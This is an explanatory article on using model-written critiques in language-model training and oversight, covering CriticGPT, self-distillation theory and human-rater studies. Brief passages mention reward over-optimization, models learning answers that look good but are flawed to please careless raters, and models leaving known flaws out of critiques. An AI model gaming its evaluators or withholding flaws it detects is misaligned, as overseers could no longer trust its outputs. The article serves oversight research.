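# Model-Written Critiques as Training Feedback for Language Models

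## What a critique is and where it enters training

In language model training, a critique is a prose explanation of what is right or wrong with one response to one query. The model that writes it is the critic, and the model that developers are trying to improve is the learner. The critic may be stronger or weaker than the learner, or the same model may serve as both.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) writes the critic's task as Q, A → C, meaning that a model takes a question and an answer and produces a critique. This differs from two related tasks. One is to say only whether the answer has a flaw, yes or no. The other is revision, Q, A, C → A, where a model also reads the critique and writes a new answer. In the paper's illustration, a model described the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, the critique pointed out that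 the setting is a video game, and the revised summary placed the kingdom in Minecraft. A model's ability can differ across these tasks. The paper's measurements suggested that even large models may have knowledge of flaws that they do not put into words.

The idea grew out of work on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can give useful feedback on tasks they find hard to evaluate. Several 2018 proposals, including debate between models and recursive reward modelling, had AI systems assist the human evaluator. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to critique summaries, and Anthropic's Constitutional AI had a model critique and revise its own answers against a list of written principles. Other researchers fine-tuned models on revisions that followed human-written feedback. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement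 learning to train CriticGPT to critique code. By 2026, much of the research concerned models that train directly on the text of critiques. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) surveyed this research and the older work together under the name verbal reinforcement learning.

### One wrong answer and four kinds of feedback

Suppose the learner is asked for the original price of a shirt that costs $40 after a 20% discount. It calculates 20% of the sale price, adds that back, and answers $48. But 20% off $48 leaves $38.40, so $48 can't be right. The correct answer is $50.

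This response could get a score, which here would be 0. A verifier (a program or reference answer that checks correctness) can compare $48 with $50, so no person or model has to judge the response. It could get a preference label, where a rater compares it with another response and records that the other is better. It could get a demonstration, which is a worked solution: if p is the original price, then 0.8p = 40, so p = 50. Or it could get a critique: "The shop took the 20% off the original price, so 0.8 times the original price is 40. Your answer adds 20% of the sale price instead."

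Neither the score of 0 nor the preference label shows where the response went wrong. An answer of $32 or a blank page would also score 0. The demonstration contains everything needed to solve the problem, but it isn't about the learner's response, so the learner has to work out where its own reasoning differs from the demonstration. The critique identifies the error in this particular response without giving the answer, so the learner still has to do a division.

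*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places text feedback between the extremes because it carries more information than a single bit of reward and takes less work to produce than a complete demonstration. How much work it saves depends on the task. In the shirt example, writing out the solution is hardly more work than explaining the error, but for a long program or a proof, pointing out one bad step may be much less work than writing a correct version of the whole.

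Critiques also differ a lot in what they contain. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) compares three types. The simplest only states that the solution is incorrect, which gives the same information as a score of 0. The second adds the right answer without a reason, so for the shirt it would read "incorrect, the answer is $50". Only the third evaluates the response step by step before reaching a verdict. Critiques that include the answer make experiments in this area harder to interpret. A critic often has privileged information, meaning facts such as the reference answer that the learner does not see. When a learner improves after training on that critic's output, the improvement may come mostly from the leaked answer rather than the explanation.

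### The training methods underneath

Supervised fine-tuning trains the learner to reproduce a text that someone considers worth copying. For the shirt this would be the demonstration. Training raises the probability of each token of the text (a token is a word or a piece of one), given the query x and the tokens that came before it, by minimizing

loss = − Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t),

where π is the learner's probability and the sum runs over the tokens y_t of the text.

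Preference labels need an extra stage. Developers usually first train a reward model, a model that gives a response a numerical score, on many such labels. The standard formula, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives at length, is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses to the same query. If the reward model gives the $50 response a score of 2 and the $48 response a score of 0, the predicted probability that a rater prefers $50 is about 0.88. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's actual choice. This pushes the two scores further apart when the model ranks them correctly but without confidence, and toward the opposite order when it ranks them wrongly. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding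 ten to every score would change no prediction. Once the reward model exists, the learner trains to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The score only approximates what people want, so if training goes on long enough, the score may keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimization.

In reinforcement learning the learner samples its own responses, known as rollouts, and each gets a reward from a reward model or a verifier. The update makes good rollouts likelier and bad ones less likely, and for that it needs some standard of what counts as good. A common family of methods takes the standard from the learner's other attempts at the same query:

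advantage of rollout i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G),

where G is the number of rollouts in the group. Suppose the learner tries the shirt problem four times and answers $48, $48, $32 and $50. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25. The correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. The best-known member of the family, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Notice that $48 and $32 get the same −0.25, although they come from different mistakes (the second takes the discount off again). And if all four rollouts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the learner gets nothing from the query at all. Critiques are attractive in exactly this situation, since even a hopeless attempt can have an informative critique.

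Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. A demonstration supplies one correct token at each position, whereas a teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. In the on-policy version the student writes the response and the teacher merely scores it, so that the corrections fall on the student's own mistakes. The loss is

Σ KL( student(· | x, y_<t) ‖ teacher(· | x, y_<t) ),

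summed over positions, where KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they agree. The teacher is normally a stronger model. In self-distillation it is the same model with something extra in its prompt. As Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, define the method, the student sees only the question, the self-teacher also sees context such as feedback on an earlier attempt, and training aims to preserve the improvement once the context is gone.

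### Four routes from the critic to the learner

A critic can write for a human rater. A rater comparing the $48 response with another one reads the critique first, multiplies 48 by 0.8, and marks $48 as the worse answer. Saunders and colleagues explicitly assume that judging the assistance is easier than judging the original task, just as confirming a bug is easier than finding one. The method offers no protection if the rater cannot tell a good critique from a bad one. The learner does not receive the critique's text. The rater's label is used to train a reward model, which gives the learner a numerical score.

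A critique can instead feed a reward model. Lambert describes generative reward models, which are language models that judge responses in text, often with an explanation before the verdict. A recent example, *EnGRICH* (2026), extracts evaluation criteria from human-written critiques and uses them to train a reward model on further data where only the final preference is known. The critique influences the score, but the learner again receives only the score, so an excellent critique of the $48 response that ends in a score of 0 has the same effect on the learner as a 0 with no critique. If critiques help this way, they must do so by making scores more accurate.

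The third route uses a revision. The learner, or some other model, reads the critique and writes a second response that arrives at $50. Developers then fine-tune the learner on the query followed by that second response. Tayal and colleagues note that early studies left the critique out of the training text, while later ones kept it in the prompt so that the model would learn how corrections follow from criticism. Even when the critique is left out, the learner trains on an entire corrected response, which carries far more information than a single number. Models can also improve an answer simply by trying again, and if the learner would have reached $50 that way, the critique made no difference. Saunders and colleagues therefore separate revision with a critique from revision without one.

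Finally, the learner can train on the critique directly, in two different ways. In the first, which Song and colleagues call feedback modeling, the learner trains to predict the critique token by token, given the query and its own response. It learns to explain why $48 is wrong, in the hope that this also makes it less likely to write $48.

In the second, the critique is context for self-distillation. In *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026), the student writes a response, and a feedback function produces a text from the query and response. The student and teacher then score that same response, but only the teacher has the feedback in its prompt. Training updates the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Suppose the response was "40 × 1.2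 = 48" and the critique faults the "1.2". The model should give "1.2" a lower probability with the critique in its prompt than without it, and the student learns from that gap. The probability of "40" should change little. The gap is not guaranteed to appear at the right token, so experiments have to check whether it does.

*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) tests feedback written by an external model and by the student itself. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of self-distillation, also lists compiler errors, failed unit tests and human critiques as sources of feedback. The teacher could also read the feedback and write a new response for the student to train on, which brings the method close to the revision route. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* calls this less direct because it requires another generation and the student then trains on a response that the feedback does not describe.

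Tayal and colleagues arrange methods like these along a "compression spectrum", from those that preserve the full critique to preference training, which reduces a judgement to a single scalar. Critiques for raters and for reward models fall at the scalar end. Revisions keep the correction but may drop the explanation. The critique's words directly affect the learner's weights only when the critique is used as a target or a context. Tayal and colleagues also point out that keeping the words carries a risk, because a model trained to follow critiques may follow wrong ones.

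However a critique enters training, the trained model usually doesn't have one when it answers a user. Song and colleagues base their approach on this difference. Their objective is the expected reward of the model's first response to the query alone, so a model that answers $50 only after someone has explained the discount has not yet met it.

### Replacing and supplementing human feedback

Developers want model critics partly because human feedback is expensive. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference label costs around $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from an AI model costs less than $0.01. Written critiques take longer to produce than labels. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to review code, and these contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique.

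They still missed many bugs. McAleese and colleagues also ran their critic on ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", and it identified hundreds of errors. Missed faults seem the more serious reason, since a bigger budget buys more labels but does not help raters see the faults they miss. Raters are most likely to miss faults in long or expert answers. Saunders and colleagues note that a model trained on a careless evaluator's approval might learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed.

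A critic replaces human feedback when its output is used in place of a person's judgement and nobody reads that query-response pair. It supplements human feedback when a person still judges the pair with the critique at hand, or when model-written feedback is added to human labels. Critiques written for a human rater are supplements by design. The other routes can do either, and mixtures are common. For example, Lambert reports work that sends the hard cases to people and the rest to a model. Even full replacement usually relies on earlier human work, since someone wrote the principles, the reference answers or the examples the critic learned from.

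Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while model-written preference data has low noise and high bias. If that is right, the choice between replacing human feedback and supplementing it depends on more than price. Raters who make random errors will disagree with one another, and their errors tend to cancel out with enough labels. If a critic regularly accepts "add the 20% back", collecting more of its labels will reinforce the error.

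The shirt problem is slightly misleading here because a verifier can check the answer of $50, so a critic of the $48 response supplements a program rather than replacing human judgement. Much of the research uses mathematics and code because answers there are easy to check. Those results help show whether a learner benefits from an explanation, but they are weaker evidence that a critic could stand in for a person judging an essay or medical advice, where there is no reference answer.

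## The theory of when an explanation teaches more than a score

A learner that hears only "pass" or "fail" receives at most one bit of information per rollout, and usually much less. One bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. If the learner passes with probability p, the average information in the verdict is its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

When the learner's chance of passing is p = 0.5, a pass/fail score carries exactly one bit on average. If the learner solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a pass carries log₂(100) ≈ 6.64 bits, but it happens only 1% of the time, so it adds 0.066 bits to the average. A failure is expected, so it carries about 0.0145 bits and adds 0.014. The total is about 0.08 bits per rollout, or about eight bits from a hundred rollouts.

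A critique that correctly names the first wrong step in a ten-step solution can carry up to log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits, about forty times as much as that average verdict. The relevant measure is how far the critique narrows down which responses are good. Counting the bits in its words would be misleading, because most of the information in a paragraph concerns its phrasing, and a random string has more bits per letter than any explanation.

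### What a rare reward does to the gradient

Song and colleagues turn this shortage of information into two results about training. Let e be the pass rate of the model before training. Each rollout gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, and in any one direction that estimate is the reward multiplied by the effect of making the rollout more likely. Failed rollouts have a reward of 0 and contribute nothing, so the average of the estimate and the average of its square both shrink in proportion to e. Hence

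signal-to-noise ratio = |average| / √(average square) ≤ √e.

The number of rollouts needed to get even the sign of one gradient component right grows as one over the square of this ratio, so it is at least on the order of 1/e, or about 100 rollouts at a pass rate of 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. The proof uses the raw reward, without the group average that GRPO subtracts, but subtracting it helps little. Failures then get a small negative weight, but the ratio stays close to √e as long as successes are rare. At a 1% pass rate, a group of eight rollouts contains no successes about 92% of the time.

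More rollouts would solve that problem but not the second, which concerns the model's representation (the internal features it computes from a query and a response). If every correct solution the model finds relies on the same few features, rewarding those solutions will change these features and barely change the others. Song and colleagues define the low-signal subspace as the directions in which the average squared gradient from successful rollouts falls below a threshold η. At the start of training, the reward gradient inside this subspace has a length of at most e√η, even with infinitely many rollouts.

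Failed rollouts have critiques too. When the learner trains to predict them, every critique produces a gradient on the same representation. After T steps, the expected squared movement inside the low-signal subspace is

(step size)² × (T × spread + T² × drift²).

The spread is the total variance of the critique gradients in the subspace, and the drift is the length of their average. The drift is above zero when the critiques the learner predicts differ systematically from those the critic writes.

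These results describe an idealized early phase of training. They assume that all rollouts come from the initial model and that the policy is log-linear, meaning that a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. They also require the critiques' gradients to vary in every direction of the low-signal subspace. In actual training, the rollouts change with the model, and the 1/e problem becomes less severe if the pass rate rises. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the bound for rewards accounts for changes in the weights, while the calculation for critiques uses only gradients at the initial weights.

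A more serious limitation is that the model can change without improving, and Song and colleagues state outright that they do not prove that reward rises. Neither coverage nor drift requires the critiques to be true. A critic that wrote varied and confident nonsense would also produce gradients in many directions and differ systematically from what the learner predicts. The theorem therefore gives a reason to think that critiques can change parts of the model that a rare reward cannot, but it leaves open whether those changes improve the model.

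### How many attempts a critique can save

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, assume that feedback is informative and ask how fast a learner can then improve. In their setting, the learner chooses an action, such as a complete answer, and reads feedback on it but never sees the reward. They measure success by regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best action from the start.

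The learner considers hypotheses, each a text that determines which actions earn reward. For the shirt problem, one hypothesis might be that the discount applies to the original price and another that it applies to the sale price. The critique "the shop took the 20% off the original price" contradicts the second hypothesis, so the learner drops that hypothesis. Xu and colleagues assume that the learner knows what reward each hypothesis implies, that it can tell how well a hypothesis fits a piece of feedback, and that the feedback is unbiased. Unbiased feedback can be noisy, but on average the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any other.

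Their measure of difficulty is the transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of times a learner can still be unsure of the next action's reward after reading all the feedback so far. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, at each action, two hypotheses both fit the feedback on the earlier actions but disagree about the reward of the current one. If the dimension is small, a learner can work out a lot about the reward from a little feedback.

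Suppose a solution has a fixed number of steps, each with a fixed number of options, and earns a reward only if it is completely correct. Xu and colleagues work out how the dimension grows for four kinds of feedback. The last column gives the result for five steps and ten options, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback on each attempt | Growth of the dimension | 5 steps, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
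| Whether the whole solution is correct | options to the power of steps | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | options × steps | 50 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | steps | 5 |
| The complete correct solution | constant | 1 |

Most of the saving comes from feedback that locates the error, even if it reveals no part of the answer. If the learner knows that step 1 is wrong, it can vary that step until the first error moves to step 2, which takes at most ten tries per step. If it only gets a score for the whole solution, fixing one of two errors still earns a 0, so the learner can't tell that it got closer. In another example, the learner has to guess a string of zeros and ones. A string of length 20 has over a million candidates to test if the only feedback is a reward for the whole string. If the feedback marks each digit right or wrong, the learner can work out the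 string after one guess.

For language models, these numbers exaggerate the advantage. The example assumes that every sequence of steps is equally likely at first, but a trained model already assigns more probability to sensible ones. A model with a 1% pass rate needs about 100 attempts on average for its first success, not 100,000. The exponential growth in attempts is a real concern on problems where the model's guesses are hardly better than chance.

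Xu and colleagues also prove that, by their measure, learning from feedback is no harder than learning from reward if the feedback distinguishes any two hypotheses that imply different rewards for the action under review. A critique that ends in a correct verdict should meet this condition. Its explanation may then make learning easier and should not make it harder, at least for a learner that interprets it properly.

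The dimension can overstate how hard a problem is. It is infinite for random text, as it should be, but it can also be infinite for feedback that names the best action and reveals nothing about the others, even though a learner could simply take that action. It gives an upper bound on regret but no lower bound. The theory concerns a learner that keeps past feedback in its prompt and does not change its weights, so it leaves open whether gradient training would benefit in the same way. The theory's algorithm, HELiX, has a language model write several hypotheses, take an action that is best under all of them if there is one, and otherwise try the most promising action. Its regret grows no faster than T^(3/4) with the number of rounds T, apart from slowly growing factors, so the average loss per round goes to zero. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HELiX collected more reward on Battleship and Minesweeper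 than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did.

### Where the critic gets its information

In this theory, the feedback comes from an environment that already contains the truth. A critic has to get the truth from somewhere, and a model that critiques its own response has only the query, the response and its own weights to work from, plus some randomness in sampling. In the strict sense of information theory, its critique therefore adds nothing about the right answer that these did not already contain. The critique can still help, because a model may have knowledge that it fails to use when it answers. For example, checking an answer of 48 by multiplying it by 0.8 is easier than setting up the equation that gives 50.

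Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model could gain this way. They have a model answer a question many times, let a judge score the answers, and give more weight to those with high scores. The generation-verification gap is

gap = average quality after reweighting − average quality before.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, and when it judges them it keeps 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of every hundred answers, it keeps 32 correct and 24 wrong, so accuracy among the kept answers is 57% and the gap is 17 points. If it kept 80% of both kinds, accuracy would stay at 40% and the gap would be zero. The model can teach itself only if its judgements favour its better answers over its worse ones. This is more exact than the common summary that a model can teach itself only where it judges better than it answers. A judge that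 called every answer wrong would be right 60% of the time here, compared with 40% for the model's answers, but it would be useless because it would not favour correct answers over wrong ones.

A positive gap is not quite enough to guarantee improvement. The answers must vary, since selection does nothing if they are all the same, and the learner must learn from the selected answers. The paper's lower bound on the improvement after one round of training is the gap minus the error of that update.

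The measurements covered seven model families on two mathematics benchmarks, with 128 answers per question. For the smallest models, including Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every judging method, even though the models solved some of the problems. For medium and large models, it was always positive when the judge wrote a justification along with its score, but sometimes not when the judge only labelled the answer correct or incorrect. This is modest evidence that writing out reasons improves a judgement. When the process was repeated, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, and it fell no more slowly in larger models. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size at which self-judgement begins to help may be different now.

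*Mind the Gap* studies scores, which can only select among answers that the model already gives. A revision based on a critique may give an answer that appeared in none of the 128 attempts, so the gap does not strictly limit what critiques can do. The question of whether the feedback is accurate still applies to critiques, as it does to scores.

A model that critiques its own work is the critic least likely to supply information the learner lacks. Tayal and colleagues call self-critique circular, because it works less well where the critic shares the learner's blind spots, and it cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. If the model has learned to reverse a 20% discount by adding 20%, it will probably approve $48 as the original price of an item on sale for $40.

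A stronger critic brings in knowledge from another model's training. When *Mind the Gap* paired different models as answerer and judge, the gap grew with the judge's ability and shrank with the answerer's. A fixed critic will therefore probably become less useful as its learner catches up. Developers of the most capable models have no stronger critic to use.

A critic with privileged information can be weaker than the learner and still detect that $48 is wrong, because it has the reference answer, $50. But it may not be able to identify the mistake that led to $48. Tayal and colleagues describe this failure in critics that read accurate tool output but attribute the error to the wrong cause. The other risk is that the critique leaks the answer.

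### Which distillation losses guarantee improvement

A good critique helps only if training on it changes the weights in the right direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) shows that, in self-distillation, whether a better teacher always makes a better student depends on the loss. DAgger is an older method of imitation learning in which the learner acts and an expert shows the right action in the situations the learner reached.

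For a single choice among answers y, the two losses to compare are

reverse KL = Σ student(y) log( student(y) / teacher(y) ),

forward cross-entropy = − Σ teacher(y) log student(y).

The on-policy distillation described earlier uses reverse KL as its loss. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a small idealized step on this loss can lower the student's expected reward even when the teacher is clearly better. Their counterexample has an excellent answer worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.5 and a bad one worth 0. Suppose the student gives these answers with probabilities 0.05, 0.75 and 0.20, and the teacher gives them with probabilities 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. The student's expected reward is then 0.425 and the teacher's is 0.525.

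The student gives the mediocre answer fifteen times as often as the teacher does, so minimizing reverse KL sharply lowers that answer's probability. About 72% of the lost probability goes to the bad answer, which starts out four times as likely as the excellent one. A small step lowers the student's expected reward from 0.425 to about 0.41.

With forward cross-entropy, a sufficiently small step of the same idealized kind moves every probability straight toward the teacher's. A tenth of the way there, the expected reward is 0.435. For a single choice, such a step always raises the expected reward when the teacher is better than the student, because the result is a mixture of the two. Agrawal and colleagues prove improvement for their method more generally under standard local assumptions. Forward cross-entropy also has the practical advantage of needing only samples from the teacher, so the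 teacher could be a person or an outside model whose probabilities are hidden.

Agrawal and colleagues find a further problem in how existing methods assign credit. These methods correct each token using only the disagreement between student and teacher at that token. But an early token also affects what the student writes next, and the disagreement may only show up later. In the $48 response, it may show up at "1.2", even though the mistake began with the decision to scale up the sale price. They construct a two-step problem where token-by-token correction settles at an expected reward of 1/3, while the full gradient, which also attributes later disagreement to earlier choices, reaches 2/5.

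Both counterexamples show that failure is possible, but no proof can establish how often real critiques create a teacher like the one above.

### What the theory cannot show

When these results predict a better learner, they assume a good critic. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the model is at least as good, on average, with the feedback as without it. If a false critique makes the teacher worse, training with forward cross-entropy moves the student toward that worse teacher as reliably as it would toward a better one.

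Xu and colleagues' theory allows for noise and small errors in a critic's feedback, but not for a consistent misconception. When a critic has one, a wrong hypothesis fits its feedback best, so a careful learner will discard the true hypothesis.

*Mind the Gap* tests whether the judge is good rather than assuming it. The test needs the correct answers, because without them nobody can calculate the average quality before and after. Where no verifier exists, researchers can measure the gap only with help from people whose judgement they trust.

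## Experiments with human raters who read model-written critiques

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Each rater received a passage of about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens, a question about one aspect of it, and a summary that answered the question. The rater had to list every flaw they could think of while reading only as much of the passage as necessary. Some raters worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from a model and could adopt any of them with a click.

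Raters with critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. When the summary came from a model, they found a flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for raters who worked alone, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Minor flaws made up the largest part of the increase, and raters edited only about 15% of the critiques they adopted. It isn't clear from these numbers alone whether the critiques made raters more careful or just more willing to complain.

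Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a hidden flaw that its writer recorded. Raters working alone found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, and raters with critiques found it 45% of the time. The writers also judged the raters' other complaints about their summaries. They considered 73% of complaints valid when raters worked alone and 71% when raters had critiques. Because raters with critiques complained more, valid complaints rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

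The model had learned to write critiques from the same pool of raters, so its critiques in effect let some raters benefit from the care others had taken. They were still less helpful than human-written ones. Summaries are also fairly easy for people to judge, so assistance could help only a little.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

A critic can only help a rater with flaws that it puts into words. To measure what it leaves out, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing between them. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer had a flaw. In the second, the model criticized each answer, and a person decided which critique described the more serious valid flaw. If the model's estimates pick better answers than its critiques do, the model has information about quality that it leaves out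 of its critiques.

On summaries, choosing by the bare estimate gave better answers than choosing by the critiques, and the difference was no smaller in larger models. The same happened on a logic task in which the model had to satisfy a formula. On addition and reading comprehension, choosing by the critiques gave better answers, so the size and direction of the gap depend on the task.

A gap can exist even if the model isn't leaving out a particular flaw it has noticed. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognize the style of a writer whose summaries often have flaws, and so have no specific flaw to describe. McAleese and colleagues later found reason to doubt the measurement itself. They trained classifiers to detect whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, their critics still caught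 the bug about 54% of the time, so a yes/no estimate can evidently miss flaws that a model can describe.

### How CriticGPT learned from planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, on answers to coding requests from ChatGPT's training data. Contractors edited subtle bugs into the answers, then described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this.

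The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained an invented bug or a nitpick, and how good it was overall. The overall rankings then served as preference labels for the usual training with a reward model and reinforcement learning, with critiques as the responses.

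Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of an ordinary answer was better, partly because obscure complaints are hard to verify and omissions are hard to notice. They agreed more often when they knew of a specific bug, as they did when one had been planted. Critics trained without code with planted bugs did much worse in automated tests, even on bugs that nobody had planted.

A critique from CriticGPT consists of quotations from the code, each with a comment. The more comments it contains, the more likely it is to catch a given bug, but also to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues added a search step to control this trade-off. The search forces the critic to open a new quotation, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then forces another quotation onto each of these, and so on for four rounds. That yields 4 + 3 ×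 8 = 28 critiques, from which the search picks the one with the highest value of

reward model score + length bonus × number of quotations.

Suppose one critique has two quotations and a reward model score of 1.0, and another has five quotations and a score of 0.4. With a length bonus of 0.1 per quotation, the short critique ranks higher, with a total of 1.2 against 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one ranks higher, with 1.9 against 1.6. Developers can therefore change the bonus to decide how many false alarms to accept, without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting would be best for training a learner, because finding out would require a separate round of data collection and training for each one.

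### Reviewers, critics and teams

In blind comparisons on planted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On naturally occurring errors, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. These errors came from answers that an earlier rater had scored low, with a clear description of the bug, so a person had already caught all of them. The 63% figure therefore doesn't cover errors that people miss, where a critic would be most useful.

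McAleese and colleagues also paired contractors with CriticGPT. Each contractor started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could delete, edit or add to them. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own.

| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and nitpicks | Preferred to a human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | lowest | fewest | – |
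| CriticGPT alone | higher | most | 62.8% |
| Human with CriticGPT | about the same as CriticGPT | in between | 60.4% |

CriticGPT clearly helped people write fuller reviews, but it is less clear that people improved on CriticGPT. Teams of people and CriticGPT covered no more problems than CriticGPT did alone, and the two preference rates are too close to tell apart. People did help by filtering out false complaints, since teams made fewer of them than CriticGPT alone did at any search setting with similar coverage.

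Raters can need expertise to filter out invented bugs. In one published sample, CriticGPT criticized a short encryption program for importing its library under a risky name and for discarding the tag used to verify a message. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one comment in this sample describes an invented bug. The criticism about the tag is sound, because without the tag the program can't detect whether someone altered the message, so the invented bug is presumably the one about the library. A rater who didn't know the library would find both criticisms equally convincing.

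Most of the "flawless" ChatGPT training answers that CriticGPT reviewed were not code. When the critic flagged a problem, a contractor re-examined the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. This comparison overstates the effect of reading a critique, because only the 24% figure is limited to answers the critic had flagged. Some contractors may also have accepted false complaints. Still, a critic is useful if it can direct people to the answers most worth a second look.

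In a more direct test of rater accuracy, critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not help significantly. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem and had twenty minutes to pick the one that passed the tests, without running any code. McAleese and colleagues had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but gave the critic only one attempt at each solution. They suspect that this imbalance explains the result. Training can create a similar imbalance, since it samples many responses from the model and reinforces those the rater accepts.

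The study measured critiques and ratings. Neither it nor Saunders and colleagues trained a learner on the improved labels. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs leads to a better learner, but they note that a critic can remove some human biases while introducing new ones, and that a consistent bias in the labels could make training worse.

### What planted errors can measure

Planting an error lets researchers measure how often a reviewer catches a known flaw, even on tasks without a verifier. The result is weaker evidence of how often the reviewer would catch the errors that models actually make. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were more severe than the naturally occurring ones in their tests and harder for people to find. CriticGPT without the search step had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The catch rates also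 depend on how contractors chose the bugs, since they looked for ones that an earlier critic would miss.

Another problem is that every altered response has a flaw, whereas many responses in ordinary training data do not. If ten of a hundred responses are flawed, and critiques raise the share of flaws that raters catch from 27% to 45%, as they did for the misleading summaries, raters catch 1.8 more flawed responses on average. But if the critiques also lead them to reject 2% of the ninety sound responses, that adds 1.8 wrong labels and cancels the gain. Researchers can count invented complaints in a test that contains only flawed responses, but they cannot measure how often those complaints would lead raters to reject a sound response they would otherwise have accepted.

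### Assistance that raters follow too readily

Raters over-rely on an assistant when it makes them less accurate in cases where it is wrong. Measuring this requires tasks with known answers on which the assistant sometimes fails. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had raters judge whether sentences from Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Their assistant searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output.

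The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. The assistant's verdicts were right for about 60% of these sentences, and raters without help were right for 69%. Only one of nine forms of assistance significantly improved the raters' accuracy, raising it to 73%. This form showed raters the search results and selected quotations without any reasoning or verdict.

When the assistant's verdict was right, raters without help were 71% accurate. Raters who saw only the quotations reached 79%, and those who also saw the reasoning and verdicts reached about 85%. When the verdict was wrong, the quotations alone did no detectable harm, but raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than raters without help, so overall they gained nothing reliable. Jain and colleagues also tried showing two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.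 This avoided over-reliance, but raters were no more accurate than without help.

A typical critique is more like the reasoning and verdict than the quotations. This suggests that critiques would be safer if they gave raters something to check, such as the line of code or the sentence in the source, and left the judgement to them. CriticGPT partly does this by quoting the code, but it also adds a comment that gives the rater a conclusion.

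Two studies from 2026 found the same pattern on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed raters a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model had low confidence. The raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong, so most of the gain came from raters adopting correct suggestions.

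In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks that included spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, in random order, each with a rationale. The majority answer of three raters was correct 62.5% of the time without this assistance and 61.7% with it, so the assistance seems to have had almost no effect on accuracy.

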